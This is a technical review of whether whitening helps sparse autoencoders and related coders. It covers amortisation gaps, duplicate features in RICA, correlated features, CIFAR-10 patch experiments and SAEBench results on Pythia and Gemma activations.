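*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves the general case. When inputs are made from more features than dimensions, with at least two features active at once, a linear encoder followed by a rectifier cannot recover every code, even under conditions in which a search can. The paper calls this shortfall an amortisation gap, because an autoencoder "amortises" inference by learning an encoder once, in training, and reusing it instead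 of searching for each input's code. The proof is the three-feature argument in matrix form. Exact recovery would require a diagonal matrix with as many non-zero entries as there are features, but the rank of the encoder's projections cannot exceed the number of input dimensions.

The theorem is a worst-case result because it requires exact recovery of every sparse code. O'Neill and colleagues cite earlier work in which one-pass encoders recover most codes drawn from a suitable random distribution. The theorem doesn't estimate the size of the gap, so experiments have to measure it.

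Their basic experiments used artificial data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, 3 of them active at a time. They scored each method by the average correlation between the coefficients it found and the true ones, after matching up the features.

- With the true codes available for training, an encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder.
- With the true dictionary given, a search at test time scored highest, and encoders with a hidden layer beat the SAE by nearly 10%.
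- With neither given, sparse coding scored over 10% higher than every other method. Running a search on the dictionary that the SAE had learned gave about the same score as the SAE itself.

The gap was slightly larger with 1,000 features in 200 dimensions, where they repeated the first of these comparisons.

On activations from GPT-2, the advantage of searching was much less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three methods with 16,896 features each on 406 million tokens of text. They then had GPT-4o describe 500 features per method and tested how well the descriptions predicted where the features were active.

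| Method on GPT-2 activations | Normalised reconstruction error | Average active features | Median score of the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 36 | about 0.6 |
| encoder with one hidden layer | 0.055 | 31 | 0.83 |
| sparse coding, 100 search steps | 0.070 | 19 (ignoring tiny values) | about 0.6 |

Sparse coding used about half as many features as the SAE but reconstructed less accurately, so the comparison doesn't show which code was better. The sparse coding method had also not been optimised for this scale. The larger encoder, which still works in one pass, clearly performed best.

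### Is the encoder or the dictionary at fault?

The third synthetic result suggested that the SAE's dictionary was a problem in itself. To test this directly, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, trained SAEs on artificial data that left out certain combinations of active features, then tested them on those combinations. A search with the true dictionary allowed a simple classifier to reach about 97% accuracy on the new combinations, with up to 10,000 features. The same search with an SAE's dictionary was hardly better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of the learned features pointed in substantially wrong directions, which no choice of code can correct.

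Sparse coding learned better dictionaries than SAEs when the problem was small. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, about a thousand examples were enough for its codes to correlate at 0.98 with the true codes, and SAEs did not reach that level even with more data. At 5,000 features, though, the features sparse coding learned had a cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true features, and it recovered the codes about as poorly as the SAEs did.

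For language models, the differences between sparse codes and SAE codes are small so far. On eight text-classification tasks using Gemma-2-2B activations, classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy with sparse codes, 94.6% with TopK SAE codes and 95.6% with the raw activations. In one variant studied in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), the features chosen by the encoder overlapped by about 82% with those chosen by a form of matching pursuit, a standard sparse coding algorithm. Recomputing the coefficients by least squares lowered the relative error by 0.024.

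Vafaii and colleagues report larger gains for a method that repeatedly adjusts each code so that overlapping features suppress one another. They trained it and several other methods on whitened activations from Gemma-2-2B. With 524,288 features, it scored 0.827 on a test of changing one attribute of a concept without disturbing others, compared with 0.748 for a BatchTopK SAE. So a one-pass encoder can still score below an iterative method after whitening. But the new method also updates its dictionary differently, and another iterative method with a conventional update scored only 0.685, so iterative search is evidently not enough to produce the gain.

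### More features than dimensions

When there are more features than dimensions, ICA's constraint $WW^\top = I$ cannot be satisfied, and RICA's reconstruction term penalises only departures from $W^\top W = I$. Many different $W$ meet this condition, and minimising the sparsity term tends to select poor ones.

Suppose white data come from two independent Laplace sources, and RICA has four features to describe them. In each of these three solutions, $W^\top W = I$:

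| Four features in the plane | Average sparsity penalty |
|---|---|
| one feature of length 1 on each source, two features of length 0 | 1.41 |
| two identical features of length 0.71 on each source | 2.00 |
| four features of length 0.71, spaced 45 degrees apart | 2.06 |

The first has the lowest penalty, so the two spare features vanish. Le and colleagues prevent this degenerate case by constraining the length of each row. Livezey and colleagues adopt Le and colleagues' method of projecting the rows back to a fixed length, and keep every feature at length one.

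The length constraint stops features from vanishing, but allows them to coincide. With all four features at length one, two copies of each source have a sparsity penalty of 2.83, lower than the 2.91 of the evenly spaced arrangement. The orthonormality penalty does not discourage the copies either. Livezey and colleagues show this with two pairs of perpendicular unit vectors, one pair rotated by an angle $\theta$ from the other. The squared cosines between each vector and the two vectors of the other pair are $\cos^2\theta$ and $\sin^2\theta$, which add up to one. The penalty $\|WW^\top - I\|_F^2$ therefore equals 4 for every $\theta$, including zero, where the four features are two pairs of duplicates.

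Their theorem says that such duplicates are global minima of the penalty whenever the number of features is a whole multiple of the number of dimensions. For features of length one, the penalty differs only by a constant from

$$\Big\|W^\top W - \frac{k}{n}\,I\Big\|_F^2 .$$

This penalty cannot be negative, and it is zero if $W$ consists of $k/n$ copies of the same orthonormal basis. On white data, RICA's reconstruction error is the same penalty up to a constant, so it also does not prevent duplicate features.

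Livezey and colleagues propose several replacements. One raises the entries of $WW^\top - I$ to the fourth power instead of squaring them. In the example of four vectors, this cost is $3 + \cos 4\theta$, which is highest for duplicates and lowest when the pairs are 45 degrees apart. Another, modelled on the repulsion between electric charges, adds $1/\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta_{ij}}$ for each pair of features, where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between them, so it becomes infinite if they coincide. Livezey and colleagues also minimised each cost without data, starting from two slightly perturbed copies of an orthonormal basis in 32 dimensions. The original penalty left the near-duplicates in place, while the new costs pushed them apart.

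Even with better penalties, a linear code fails in some cases where a search succeeds. Livezey and colleagues mixed known sparse sources into 32-dimensional data and tested which methods recovered the mixing matrix. With 64 sources, 12 of them active at a time, every method succeeded for some setting of the sparsity weight. As the number of sources grew, ICA with the original penalty failed early and every other version of ICA eventually failed, while sparse coding continued to work. The ICA methods also got worse when fewer sources were active, although sparser data should make the problem easier. This is probably because a linear code cannot benefit from the sparsity, since an inactive feature still has a non-zero projection whenever it overlaps with an active one.

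Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that decoding a million features, with 100 active at a time, takes about 920 dimensions with nonlinear methods and about 20,000 with linear ones. Both figures leave out unknown constant factors, so only the rough contrast is meaningful.

The features of a language-model SAE also do not become nearly perpendicular by themselves. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) fine-tuned SAEs with 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, with and without a penalty on the squared inner products between decoder features. The overlap between features was largest without the penalty and fell steadily as they strengthened it. After they adapted the language model to the SAE, its accuracy on school mathematics problems stayed about the same. Their penalty is the kind that Livezey and colleagues analysed, so a low value does not rule out a few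 near-duplicate features.

### When the causes are correlated

Even with a complete dictionary, whitening makes the true features perpendicular only if their activations are uncorrelated. Let $x = As$, where $A$ is square and invertible and the activations $s$ have unit variance and correlation matrix $R$. A whitening matrix $V$ turns the features into the columns of $B = VA$. White data must satisfy $BRB^\top = I$, and therefore

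$$B^\top B = R^{-1}.$$

The original features do not appear on the right-hand side, so the angles between the features after whitening depend only on how their activations correlate.

Whitening makes the cosine between two features with correlation $\rho$ equal to $-\rho$. Suppose the features are perpendicular in the raw data and have a correlation of 0.5. ZCA whitening moves them from (1, 0) and (0, 1) to about (1.12, −0.30) and (−0.30, 1.12), which are 120 degrees apart. With a correlation of −0.5, they would end up 60 degrees apart. ICA with orthonormal rows can represent neither arrangement. In the 120-degree case, its closest fit is two perpendicular features, each 15 degrees from the true one.

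Whitening thus makes the encoder's task harder here. The features were orthonormal in the raw data, so a soft threshold gave the exact sparse code. After whitening they are no longer orthogonal, and each active feature also projects onto the other. Negative correlation, which puts the features at 60 degrees, is arguably worse for a rectified encoder than positive correlation, which puts them at 120. At 60 degrees, one active feature gives the other a positive projection half as large as its own, and the encoder needs a threshold to remove it. At 120 degrees that projection is negative, so the rectifier removes it when only one feature is active.

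An SAE with too few units can also mix correlated features when trained on raw data. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an SAE with a single unit on inputs made from two perpendicular features. When the features were independent, the unit learned only the first. When the second occurred only with the first, the unit also included the second, at about a quarter of the first's weight, because this lowered the reconstruction error. When each feature tended to occur without the other, the unit included a negative amount of the second. SAEs with two units learned the true features when these were positively or negatively correlated, as long as neither occurred only with the other.

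The correlations in these experiments are moderate. When the second feature is active only if the first is, the correlation is 0.40, and whitening would put the features 113 degrees apart. In a milder case, where the second feature is active 20% of the time with the first and 10% of the time without it, the correlation is 0.13 and the angle would be 98 degrees. A correlation this weak may matter little for a single pair, but an SAE has thousands of features. Chanin and colleagues looked for the same mixing in Gemma-2-2B by adding 64 units to trained SAEs and checking whether the old features shifted along the new ones. The old features shifted at every SAE size up to 65,536 units, most strongly in the smallest SAEs.

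Networks may learn overlapping directions for correlated features because the overlap lowers the training loss. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words occur in a passage. With strong compression or weight decay, words that occur together got overlapping directions, so that "December" helped to reconstruct "Christmas". The months formed a circle, as they do in real language models. Much of this overlap lies in directions of high variance, which whitening shrinks, so whitening would tend to reduce the overlap between related features. That could make the features easier to tell apart, but it also removes part of the geometry that an interpretability researcher might want to study.

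In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that an SAE for a vision model treats the patches of an image as independent, although neighbouring patches often show the same object. Shuffling the patches changes neither the total loss nor the covariance matrix, so whitening does not remove this dependence either. When they added a training-loss term linking neighbouring patches, the SAE recovered the true features better in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

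### A present-day SAE against the conditions

The standard language-model SAE, as Chanin and colleagues describe it, has separate encoder and decoder matrices, a bias for each, and an activation function such as ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK. It meets almost none of the conditions for the equivalence.

| Condition | What it is needed for | Typical language-model SAE |
|---|---|---|
| tied weights | linking autoencoders to RICA | separate encoder and decoder |
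| linear activation | linking autoencoders to RICA | ReLU, JumpReLU or TopK |
| no biases | linking autoencoders to RICA | biases in encoder and decoder |
| a penalty $g$ on the code | linking autoencoders to RICA | L1 penalty in some, no penalty in TopK and BatchTopK |
| code equal to $Wx$ | linking sparse coding to RICA | one pass, but with a threshold |
| no more features than dimensions | linking RICA to ICA | 16,384 to 524,288 features for the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B |
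| reconstruction weight going to infinity | linking RICA to ICA | finite weight, imperfect reconstruction |
| white data | linking RICA to ICA | usually raw activations |
| uncorrelated causes | making the true features perpendicular after whitening | correlated features |

Some of these departures matter more than others. Opposite pairs of units can make up for the rectifier if the biases are zero, as the previous section showed, but most units in a large SAE have no partner. Separate weights undo the central step of the proof. For a linear autoencoder with encoder $W_e$ and decoder $W_d$, the first lemma gives, on white data,

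$$\frac1m\sum_i\big\|W_dW_ex^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\big\|_2^2 = \big\|W_dW_e - I\big\|_F^2 .$$

With as many features as dimensions, any invertible encoder gives zero reconstruction error if the decoder is its inverse, so the error no longer favours perpendicular features, even though the data are white. This helps when the causes are correlated, because the autoencoder can represent features 120 degrees apart, which ICA with orthonormal rows cannot.

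Whitening the activations would change only one row of the table, so if whitening improves such an SAE, the equivalence with ICA can hardly be the reason. More plausible reasons are that whitening reweights the reconstruction errors and makes the units' activity more even, as described earlier.

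## Evidence from image patches

Johnson and Corcoran based the experimental part of their claim on two 2011 papers by Adam Coates and co-workers, which they said had shown that "switched-linear coding schemes perform best when combined with pre-whitened data". A proper test would score a switched-linear coder on both whitened and raw input, with everything else unchanged. Only a small part of the cited work makes this comparison.

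### Clustering needs whitening, autoencoders may not

The first paper is by Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*. Most of its experiments use CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes. The pipeline has six steps:

1. Cut random patches of 6 by 6 pixels from the training images. With three colour channels, each patch is a list of 108 numbers.
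2. Subtract each patch's own mean and divide by its own standard deviation, which evens out brightness and contrast.
3. Optionally, apply ZCA whitening.
4. Learn up to 1,600 features from the patches, without using the class labels.
5. Compute the code at all 729 patch positions in an image and add up the codes within each quarter of the image.
6. Train a linear classifier on the resulting 6,400 numbers.

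For step 4 they tried a sparse autoencoder and a sparse restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probabilistic network with binary hidden units. They also tried Gaussian mixtures, which model the data as overlapping clouds, and K-means. K-means came with two encoders. The hard code is 1 for the nearest centroid and 0 for all others, and the triangle code measures how much closer than average each centroid is. These are the final test scores with 1,600 features:

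| Method, on whitened patches | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| K-means, triangle code | 77.9% |
| sparse autoencoder | 73.4% |
| sparse RBM | 72.4% |
| K-means, hard code | 68.6% |

Triangle K-means with 4,000 features reached 79.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, better than any previously published result. But all these scores come from whitened patches, so they only show how the methods compare with each other.

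Coates and colleagues compared whitened and raw patches in a separate set of cross-validation curves, for 100 to 1,600 features. Whitening was crucial only for the clustering methods. For autoencoders and RBMs, they describe its effect as "somewhat ambiguous". It helped the RBM considerably with 100 features, but the advantage disappeared with more. In their introduction, they say that whitening gives "uniformly better performance" whichever learning algorithm one chooses, but the results section is the better guide because it describes the curves themselves.

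Tuning may have affected the ambiguous result for the autoencoder and the RBM. Both have several settings, which Coates and colleagues tuned once for each patch size because tuning every combination was impractical. Settings that suit whitened patches may not suit raw ones, so the true effect of whitening could be larger or smaller than the curves suggest.

A bigger problem for Johnson and Corcoran is that the autoencoder and the RBM both used a sigmoid, so neither is switched linear. Triangle K-means is the only switched linear coder in the paper, and it fits the definition only loosely. It needed whitening, but so did hard K-means, whose output is always 0 or 1. The two share a training method but have different encoders, so the need for whitening more likely comes from the training method than from the encoder.

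### Why K-means depends on the variances

K-means places its centroids to minimise the average squared distance from each input to its nearest centroid. High-variance directions contribute most to that distance, so on raw patches K-means uses most of its centroids to cover them. Coates and colleagues similarly explain that the clustering methods cannot handle correlations in the data, because K-means relies on Euclidean distance and their Gaussian mixtures assume that coordinates are uncorrelated within each component.

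The best arrangement of centroids can change, as a small calculation shows. With two independent Laplace-distributed coordinates, four centroids can lie either one on each half of each axis or all in a row along the first axis.

| Variances of the two coordinates | Squared error, one centroid per half-axis | Squared error, four in a row |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.88 | 1.18 |
| 4 and 0.25 | at least 1.06 | 0.96 |

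On white data, the centroids do better on the two axes, which are the independent components, than in a row. They also do better there than on the diagonals, where one centroid in each quadrant gives 1.00. When the variances are unequal, the row does better, and no centroid represents the second component.

K-means on white data can therefore do something very like ICA. Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse*, set out to explain why whitened K-means had done so well in these experiments, and their main result connects K-means to ICA in this way. The result is consistent with the filters that Coates and colleagues learned by clustering whitened patches, which were sharply localised and very similar to those of the autoencoder and the RBM. So the closest link between ICA and these experiments is through K-means, which is not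 one of the three methods in the equivalence.

Later work on patch dictionaries kept the whitening step. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Patches in Deep Convolutional Kernels Methods* (Thiry, Belilovsky and colleagues, 2021) treats whitening as a change in the distance between patches. This distance weights the differences between patches by the inverse covariance, just as whitening weights reconstruction errors. For each image patch, the encoder marks the nearest 40% of the dictionary's patches. With a dictionary of 60,000 random patches, this method reached 86.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

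Thiry and colleagues also list results for a five-layer kernel method, which classifies images by a fixed formula for their similarity. It scored 77.7% with no step fitted to the data and 8.1 points more with ZCA whitening. This is a large effect, but this method also depends on a fixed measure of similarity, which cannot adjust to the variances as an autoencoder's weights can during training.

### Learning filters from raw patches

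Le and colleagues looked directly at the filters learned by standard ICA and RICA. They trained both methods on 20,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels from 11 natural images, once raw and once after 1/f whitening with a low-pass filter. Judging mainly by eye, they found that ICA's filters were noisy and RICA's were clear, with or without whitening. They also report that RICA's codes had higher kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are, but give no numbers.

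Neither set of patches was exactly white, so the experiment does not show that better whitening would have removed the noise. The low-pass filter may have contributed to the noise, because it leaves almost no variance in the directions that carry the finest detail, and complete ICA has to span those directions too.

Le and colleagues then tested RICA's features on STL-10, a set of larger photographs with only 500 labelled training images per class. With 1,600 features they got 52.9%, compared with 51.5% for triangle K-means, a difference within the error bars. They also plotted the cross-validation accuracy of ICA and RICA on raw and whitened patches, but did not quantify the difference whitening made. They concluded from the plot that RICA did best when overcomplete, with eight times as many features as dimensions, which standard ICA cannot have.

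They suggested that the result with autoencoders and RBMs was ambiguous because whitening probably matters little for these models, since by their two lemmas the "reconstruction cost captures whitening". This is only loosely right, because the first lemma assumes that the data are already white. A better explanation for why autoencoders tolerate unwhitened data is that, like RICA, they can leave out low-variance directions. The lemmas also apply only by analogy to the autoencoders in the Coates experiments, which were sigmoid rather than linear.

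In one paper, Le and colleagues used the equivalence to explain why autoencoders can work without whitening, but Johnson and Corcoran cited that paper to support the statement that rectified autoencoders and related models perform best with whitening.

### When the learning rule needs white input

Dodds, Livezey and DeWeese (2019) made a cleaner comparison for sparse coding in *Spatial whitening in the retina may be necessary for V1 to learn* (V1 is the primary visual cortex). They trained two models on 300,000 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, in both raw and exactly whitened form. One was conventional sparse coding, with a dictionary trained by gradient descent. The other was SAILnet, a network of simulated spiking neurons with local learning rules, meaning that the change in each connection's strength depends only on its current strength and the spikes of the two neurons it joins.

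Conventional sparse coding learned edge-like features from both raw and whitened patches, though somewhat faster and more accurately from whitened ones. SAILnet learned them only from whitened patches. On raw patches it learned broad patterns of low spatial frequency, and none of the settings that Dodds and colleagues tried produced localised features.

Nobody knows the true features of photographs, so the test was repeated on synthetic data made from 256 known features in 256 dimensions. The data were rescaled in steps, from nearly equal variances to the very unequal variances of natural images. Each model's score was the median similarity between the true features and their closest learned features. Conventional sparse coding recovered the features well at every step. SAILnet succeeded on the nearly white data but did no better than chance with the variances of natural images.

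This happens because of how SAILnet updates its features. Gradient descent updates each feature using the error that remains after all active features have contributed to the reconstruction. A SAILnet neuron has no access to the other neurons' contributions, so it learns as though it had to reconstruct the whole input alone. The best single feature for reconstructing the input points along the direction of greatest variance, which is also why a single RICA feature with a large reconstruction weight aligns with the strong axis. Inhibition between neurons normally makes their features differ, but it uses correlated activity as a sign that features are similar, and strong correlations in the input make that sign less reliable.

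Dodds and colleagues also built a version in which each connection could use the neuron's membrane potential, which sums all the input the neuron receives. This version learned edge-like features from raw patches. So whether this kind of sparse code needs whitened input depends on what information the learning rule can use. The sparse coding objective itself does not require whitening, at least for learning recognisable features.

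### Separating the encoder from the training

The experiments so far mostly concern how whitening affects learning, whereas Johnson and Corcoran's sentence is about coding schemes. The effects of learning and coding are hard to separate in the first Coates paper, because triangle K-means, which beat the sparse autoencoder by 4.5 points, had both a different dictionary and a different encoder.

Coates and Ng (2011), in *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization*, separated the effects of training and encoding by combining each dictionary with several encoders. They used almost the same pipeline, with 1,600 features of length one. Each feature had one output for positive projections and one for negative, so the soft threshold used the opposite pairs discussed earlier. These are some of their cross-validation results on CIFAR-10, in percent. OMP-1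 is a close relative of K-means.

| Dictionary | Its usual encoder | Soft threshold | Sparse coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| random numbers | 70.5 | 73.2 | 74.0 |
| random patches | 76.0 | 78.1 | 76.6 |
| sparse autoencoder | 74.8 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| sparse RBM | 74.1 | 78.3 | 76.7 |
| OMP-1 | 71.4 | 78.9 | 78.7 |
| sparse coding | 77.9 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

The encoder evidently matters a lot. Keeping the same features but replacing the sigmoid with a soft threshold raised the RBM's score by 4.2 points and the autoencoder's by 1.9. With the soft threshold, every dictionary except random numbers scored within about two points of the others. With the sparse coding dictionary, the soft threshold scored 78.9% on the test set and a full search scored 78.8%. An OMP-1 dictionary of 6,000 features with the soft threshold scored 81.5%, the best known result on CIFAR-10 at the time.

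For random patches and random numbers, the usual encoder was a soft threshold of zero. With opposite pairs, a threshold of zero makes the rectified autoencoder's loss equal to RICA's. Positive thresholds break this equality but worked best on these whitened patches, scoring 2.1 and 2.7 points higher.

These results support the view that switched-linear encoders are good encoders, but they cannot show that whitening helps, because Coates and Ng whitened every pixel patch they used.

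One of their experiments used unwhitened input. For Caltech 101, a set of photographs in 101 object categories, they replaced pixels with SIFT descriptors, which are lists of 128 numbers that summarise the edge directions around a point. The soft threshold scored 67.7% with the sparse coding dictionary and 64.3% with randomly chosen descriptors as the dictionary, while a full search scored 72.6% with either dictionary.

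The experiment does not isolate the effect of the missing whitening, because it also differed in its descriptors, its pooling and its number of labels, with just 30 training images per class. Coates and Ng attributed the gap to two other causes, the fixed threshold and the shortage of labels. When they set the threshold separately for each input, so that exactly 20 coefficients were non-zero, the score rose from 67.7% to 70.1%. They also had good evidence that the shortage of labels mattered. On STL-10, with whitened pixels and 100 labelled images per class, the soft threshold scored 54.9% and sparse coding 59.0%, so a gap of about four points can appear on whitened data too.

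Whitening could still have helped with the first cause, since a shared threshold works better when the data have equal variances. Confirming this would require a run on whitened descriptors.

### The missing comparison

In *Compute Less to Get More*, Lederer and Guadarrama (2014) made the comparison that Coates and Ng had left out. They encoded 9 by 9 pixel patches from CIFAR-10 with a soft threshold, using random patches as the dictionary. They switched contrast normalisation and whitening on and off separately. Each patch has 243 dimensions, so the smaller of their two dictionaries is complete and the larger is twice overcomplete.

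| Preprocessing | 243 features | 486 features |
|---|---|---|
| none | 32.50% | 31.67% |
| contrast normalisation only | 63.65% | 66.14% |
| whitening only | 65.01% | 67.08% |
| both | 64.34% | 67.84% |

For random patches, whitening doubles the accuracy compared with no preprocessing, and Lederer and Guadarrama call it "very beneficial", but contrast normalisation alone does nearly as well. Without either step, the pixel values are presumably all positive, so the projection of any patch onto any other is positive too. The threshold then hardly ever produces a zero, and overall brightness dominates the code. Both treatments fix this by subtracting a mean.

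Once the patches are contrast-normalised, as in both Coates papers, whitening raises accuracy by 0.7 points with 243 features and 1.7 points with 486. Each accuracy has a standard error of about half a point because the test set has 10,000 images, so the smaller gain could be due to chance, but the larger one probably isn't. Doubling the number of features raised accuracy by more than whitening did with either number. The gain from whitening might keep growing as features are added, but two sizes are too few to establish a trend.

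A dictionary of random patches gives the fairest test of the claim for a soft threshold, because it needs no training that whitening could help or hinder. The test still doesn't isolate the encoder, because the patches are themselves preprocessed and whitening therefore changes the features as well as the input.

Neither Coates paper tested a rectified autoencoder, the subject of Johnson and Corcoran's paper, but Konda and colleagues did in 2014. They contrast-normalised whole CIFAR-10 images, kept the principal components that hold 99% of the variance, and trained several autoencoders on the result, with and without whitening. They then encoded the images with a rectifier without biases, which is switched linear, regardless of the activation each model had used in training.

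Their two best results, 64.1% and 63.9%, both came from unwhitened components. They got the first by fine-tuning the network with class labels, which can rescale the directions. That can't explain the second, which came from an autoencoder that fine-tuning did not improve. Whole images have many more weak directions than small patches do, mostly fine detail, and exact whitening gives each of these as much variance as the strong ones. So whitening may work better for patches of 6 by 6 pixels than for images of 32 by 32.

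Johnson and Corcoran's claim therefore holds for triangle K-means on small patches, where the need for whitening comes mainly from the clustering. It holds weakly for the soft threshold, based on evidence that appeared a year after they wrote. It has little support as a general statement about switched-linear coders, and for rectified autoencoders, the best results on CIFAR-10 images are evidence against it.

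## Evidence from language-model activations

In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Saraswatula and Klindt compared whitened and raw input for SAEs trained on activations from two small language models, Pythia-160M (layer 8, 768 dimensions) and Gemma-2-2B (layer 12, 2,304 dimensions). For each SAE trained on PCA-whitened activations, they trained another on raw activations, with the same settings and the same 500 million tokens of text in the same order.

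The SAEs had 16,384 or 65,536 features. Some were ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty weight of 0.012, 0.02 or 0.06, and the others were TopK SAEs that kept 80 or 160 active features per token.

### What the benchmark measures

Saraswatula and Klindt scored their SAEs on five measures from SAEBench, a standard suite of tests. Two of these concern reconstruction. One is the share of variance explained. The other, the cross-entropy score, measures how well the language model still predicts the next token when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means the replacement doesn't make the predictions worse.

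The other three measures test whether single features match concepts that people can name. Sparse probing uses yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a biography describes a nurse. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which averages each feature's activity over the text, picks the features whose averages differ most between the two classes, and trains a simple classifier on them with 4,000 examples. The score is the classifier's accuracy on 1,000 new examples. Saraswatula and Klindt let the classifier use only one feature.

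Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biased examples, such as a set in which all doctors are men. The test switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains one classifier per class, such as one per profession. It switches off the features one classifier relies on most and measures how much more that classifier's accuracy drops than the others'. Each test switched off 20 features here.

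| Measure | ReLU, raw | ReLU, whitened | TopK, raw | TopK, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy score | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
| Explained variance | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |
| Sparse probing, one feature | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| SCR | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| TPP | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |

Whitening raised probing accuracy by about 5.5 points for both ReLU and TopK SAEs. The ReLU SAEs also improved on SCR and TPP, while the TopK SAEs showed no significant change on either. Reconstruction got worse throughout. Explained variance fell by about 5%, which Saraswatula and Klindt call modest, but unexplained variance grew by 22% for the ReLU SAEs and 26% for the TopK SAEs.

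### Which gains to believe

The paper's most striking result, a 372% improvement in TPP from a starting score close to zero, is also among its least trustworthy. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested the SAEBench measures on artificial data with known features. With ten features switched off, TPP had almost no correlation with how well an SAE had recovered the true features. A perfect SAE, built from the true features, ranked below 11 of 35 trained ones on SCR. Chanin advises against using either measure.

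TPP and SCR scores can also fall during training, so an SAE can score higher because it has learned less. This is a concern here because the whitened SAEs reconstruct less accurately. Chanin saw TPP fall during training when the test switched off 50 or more features, and SCR fall for two of four SAEs when it switched off ten. The size of the effect with 20 features switched off is unclear.

Sparse probing is a more reliable measure. On the artificial data, single-feature probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with feature recovery for concepts that matched one true feature. Chanin also repeated each test five times on one SAE for Gemma-2-2B. If two SAEs are scored once each, their single-feature probing scores must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gain of 0.055 is larger than this and is averaged over many pairs.

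The number of pairs is unclear. Two models, two sizes and three penalties make 12 ReLU pairs, and the TopK settings add eight, for 20 pairs, or 40 SAEs. But the paper describes 40 configurations, 24 ReLU and 16 TopK, each trained with and without whitening, which would be 80 SAEs. Most likely the 40 already counts both members of each pair. Either way, all the pairs come from one layer in each of two models, so even very small p-values are weak evidence about other models.

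The ReLU comparison also does not control for sparsity. A raw TopK SAE and its whitened twin have the same number of active features by design, but ReLU twins share only the penalty weight, and the paper does not report how many of their features are active. Whitening changes the size of the coefficients, so the same weight can produce a different sparsity. Even the raw TopK SAEs scored better on SCR and TPP than the whitened ReLU SAEs. An unsuitable penalty weight for the raw ReLU SAEs could explain most of the improvement on these two tests. It cannot explain the probing gain, because the TopK SAEs show that gain too.

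### The same SAE in other coordinates

The equivalence with ICA needs the squared error in whitened coordinates, but Saraswatula and Klindt measured it after transforming each reconstruction back. With mean $\mu$ and whitening matrix $V$, their SAE computes

$$f = \sigma\big(W_e V(x-\mu) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat x = \mu + V^{-1}\big(W_d f + b_d\big).$$

Now define new weights and biases:

$$W_e' = W_eV,\quad W_d' = V^{-1}W_d,\quad b_e' = b_e - W_eV\mu,\quad b_d' = \mu + V^{-1}b_d .$$

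The two equations become $f = \sigma(W_e'x + b_e')$ and $\hat x = W_d'f + b_d'$. This is an ordinary SAE on raw activations, with the same codes and the same error. Conversely, one can rewrite any ordinary SAE in the whitened form, because $V$ is invertible. Whitening therefore changes nothing about what the SAE can compute. (This needs separate encoder and decoder weights. With tied weights, $W_e'$ and $W_d'$ would generally not be transposes of each other.)

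The first lemma also fails for this kind of training. For a linear autoencoder with tied weights, transforming the error back means that the original variances weight the departures from orthonormality, just as they do on raw data. In the two-pixel example, the departures are still weighted by 8 and 2.

If whitening still changes the trained SAE, the cause must be the sparsity rule, the limits on feature length, the initial weights or the optimiser.

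**The L1 penalty.** The paper does not state how it limited the length of the decoder vectors. Suppose it kept them at length one in whitened coordinates. A feature along a principal direction with variance $d$ then has length $\sqrt d$ in the original coordinates. For an input that lies $s$ standard deviations along this direction, the best coefficient minimises $d(s-f)^2 + \lambda f$, which gives $f = s - \lambda/(2d)$. A raw SAE minimises $(s\sqrt d - f)^2 + \lambda f$ instead. The best code is zero if $s$ is below a threshold, which for the two-pixel data and $\lambda = 1$ comes to:

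| Input and penalty | Error measured in | Threshold, variance 8 | Threshold, variance 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| raw | original coordinates | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| whitened | original coordinates | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| whitened | whitened coordinates | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The weak direction has twice the threshold of the strong one on raw data and four times the threshold in Saraswatula and Klindt's scheme, so their L1 penalty favours strong directions more than raw training does. Their claim that the method "gives equal importance to all directions in the data" would hold for this objective only if they also measured the error in whitened coordinates.

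**The TopK rule.** With TopK, whitening has the opposite effect. If decoder vectors again have length one, as in the TopK training of Delisle and Tan, a raw TopK SAE compares features by the size of their contribution in the original coordinates, while a whitened one compares them in standard deviations. For example, suppose $K = 1$ and an input lies 1 standard deviation along the strong direction and 1.2 along the weak one. The raw SAE compares 2.83 with 1.70, keeps the strong direction and has a squared error of 2.88. The whitened SAE compares 1 with 1.2, keeps the weak direction and has a squared error of 8. The whitened SAE therefore selects the direction that gives the higher value of its own loss, which could be one reason why the explained variance fell.

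### A cause that both types share

The L1 and TopK rules shift the balance between directions in opposite ways, yet the probing gains were almost identical. This makes a shared cause more likely, and there are at least three possible ones.

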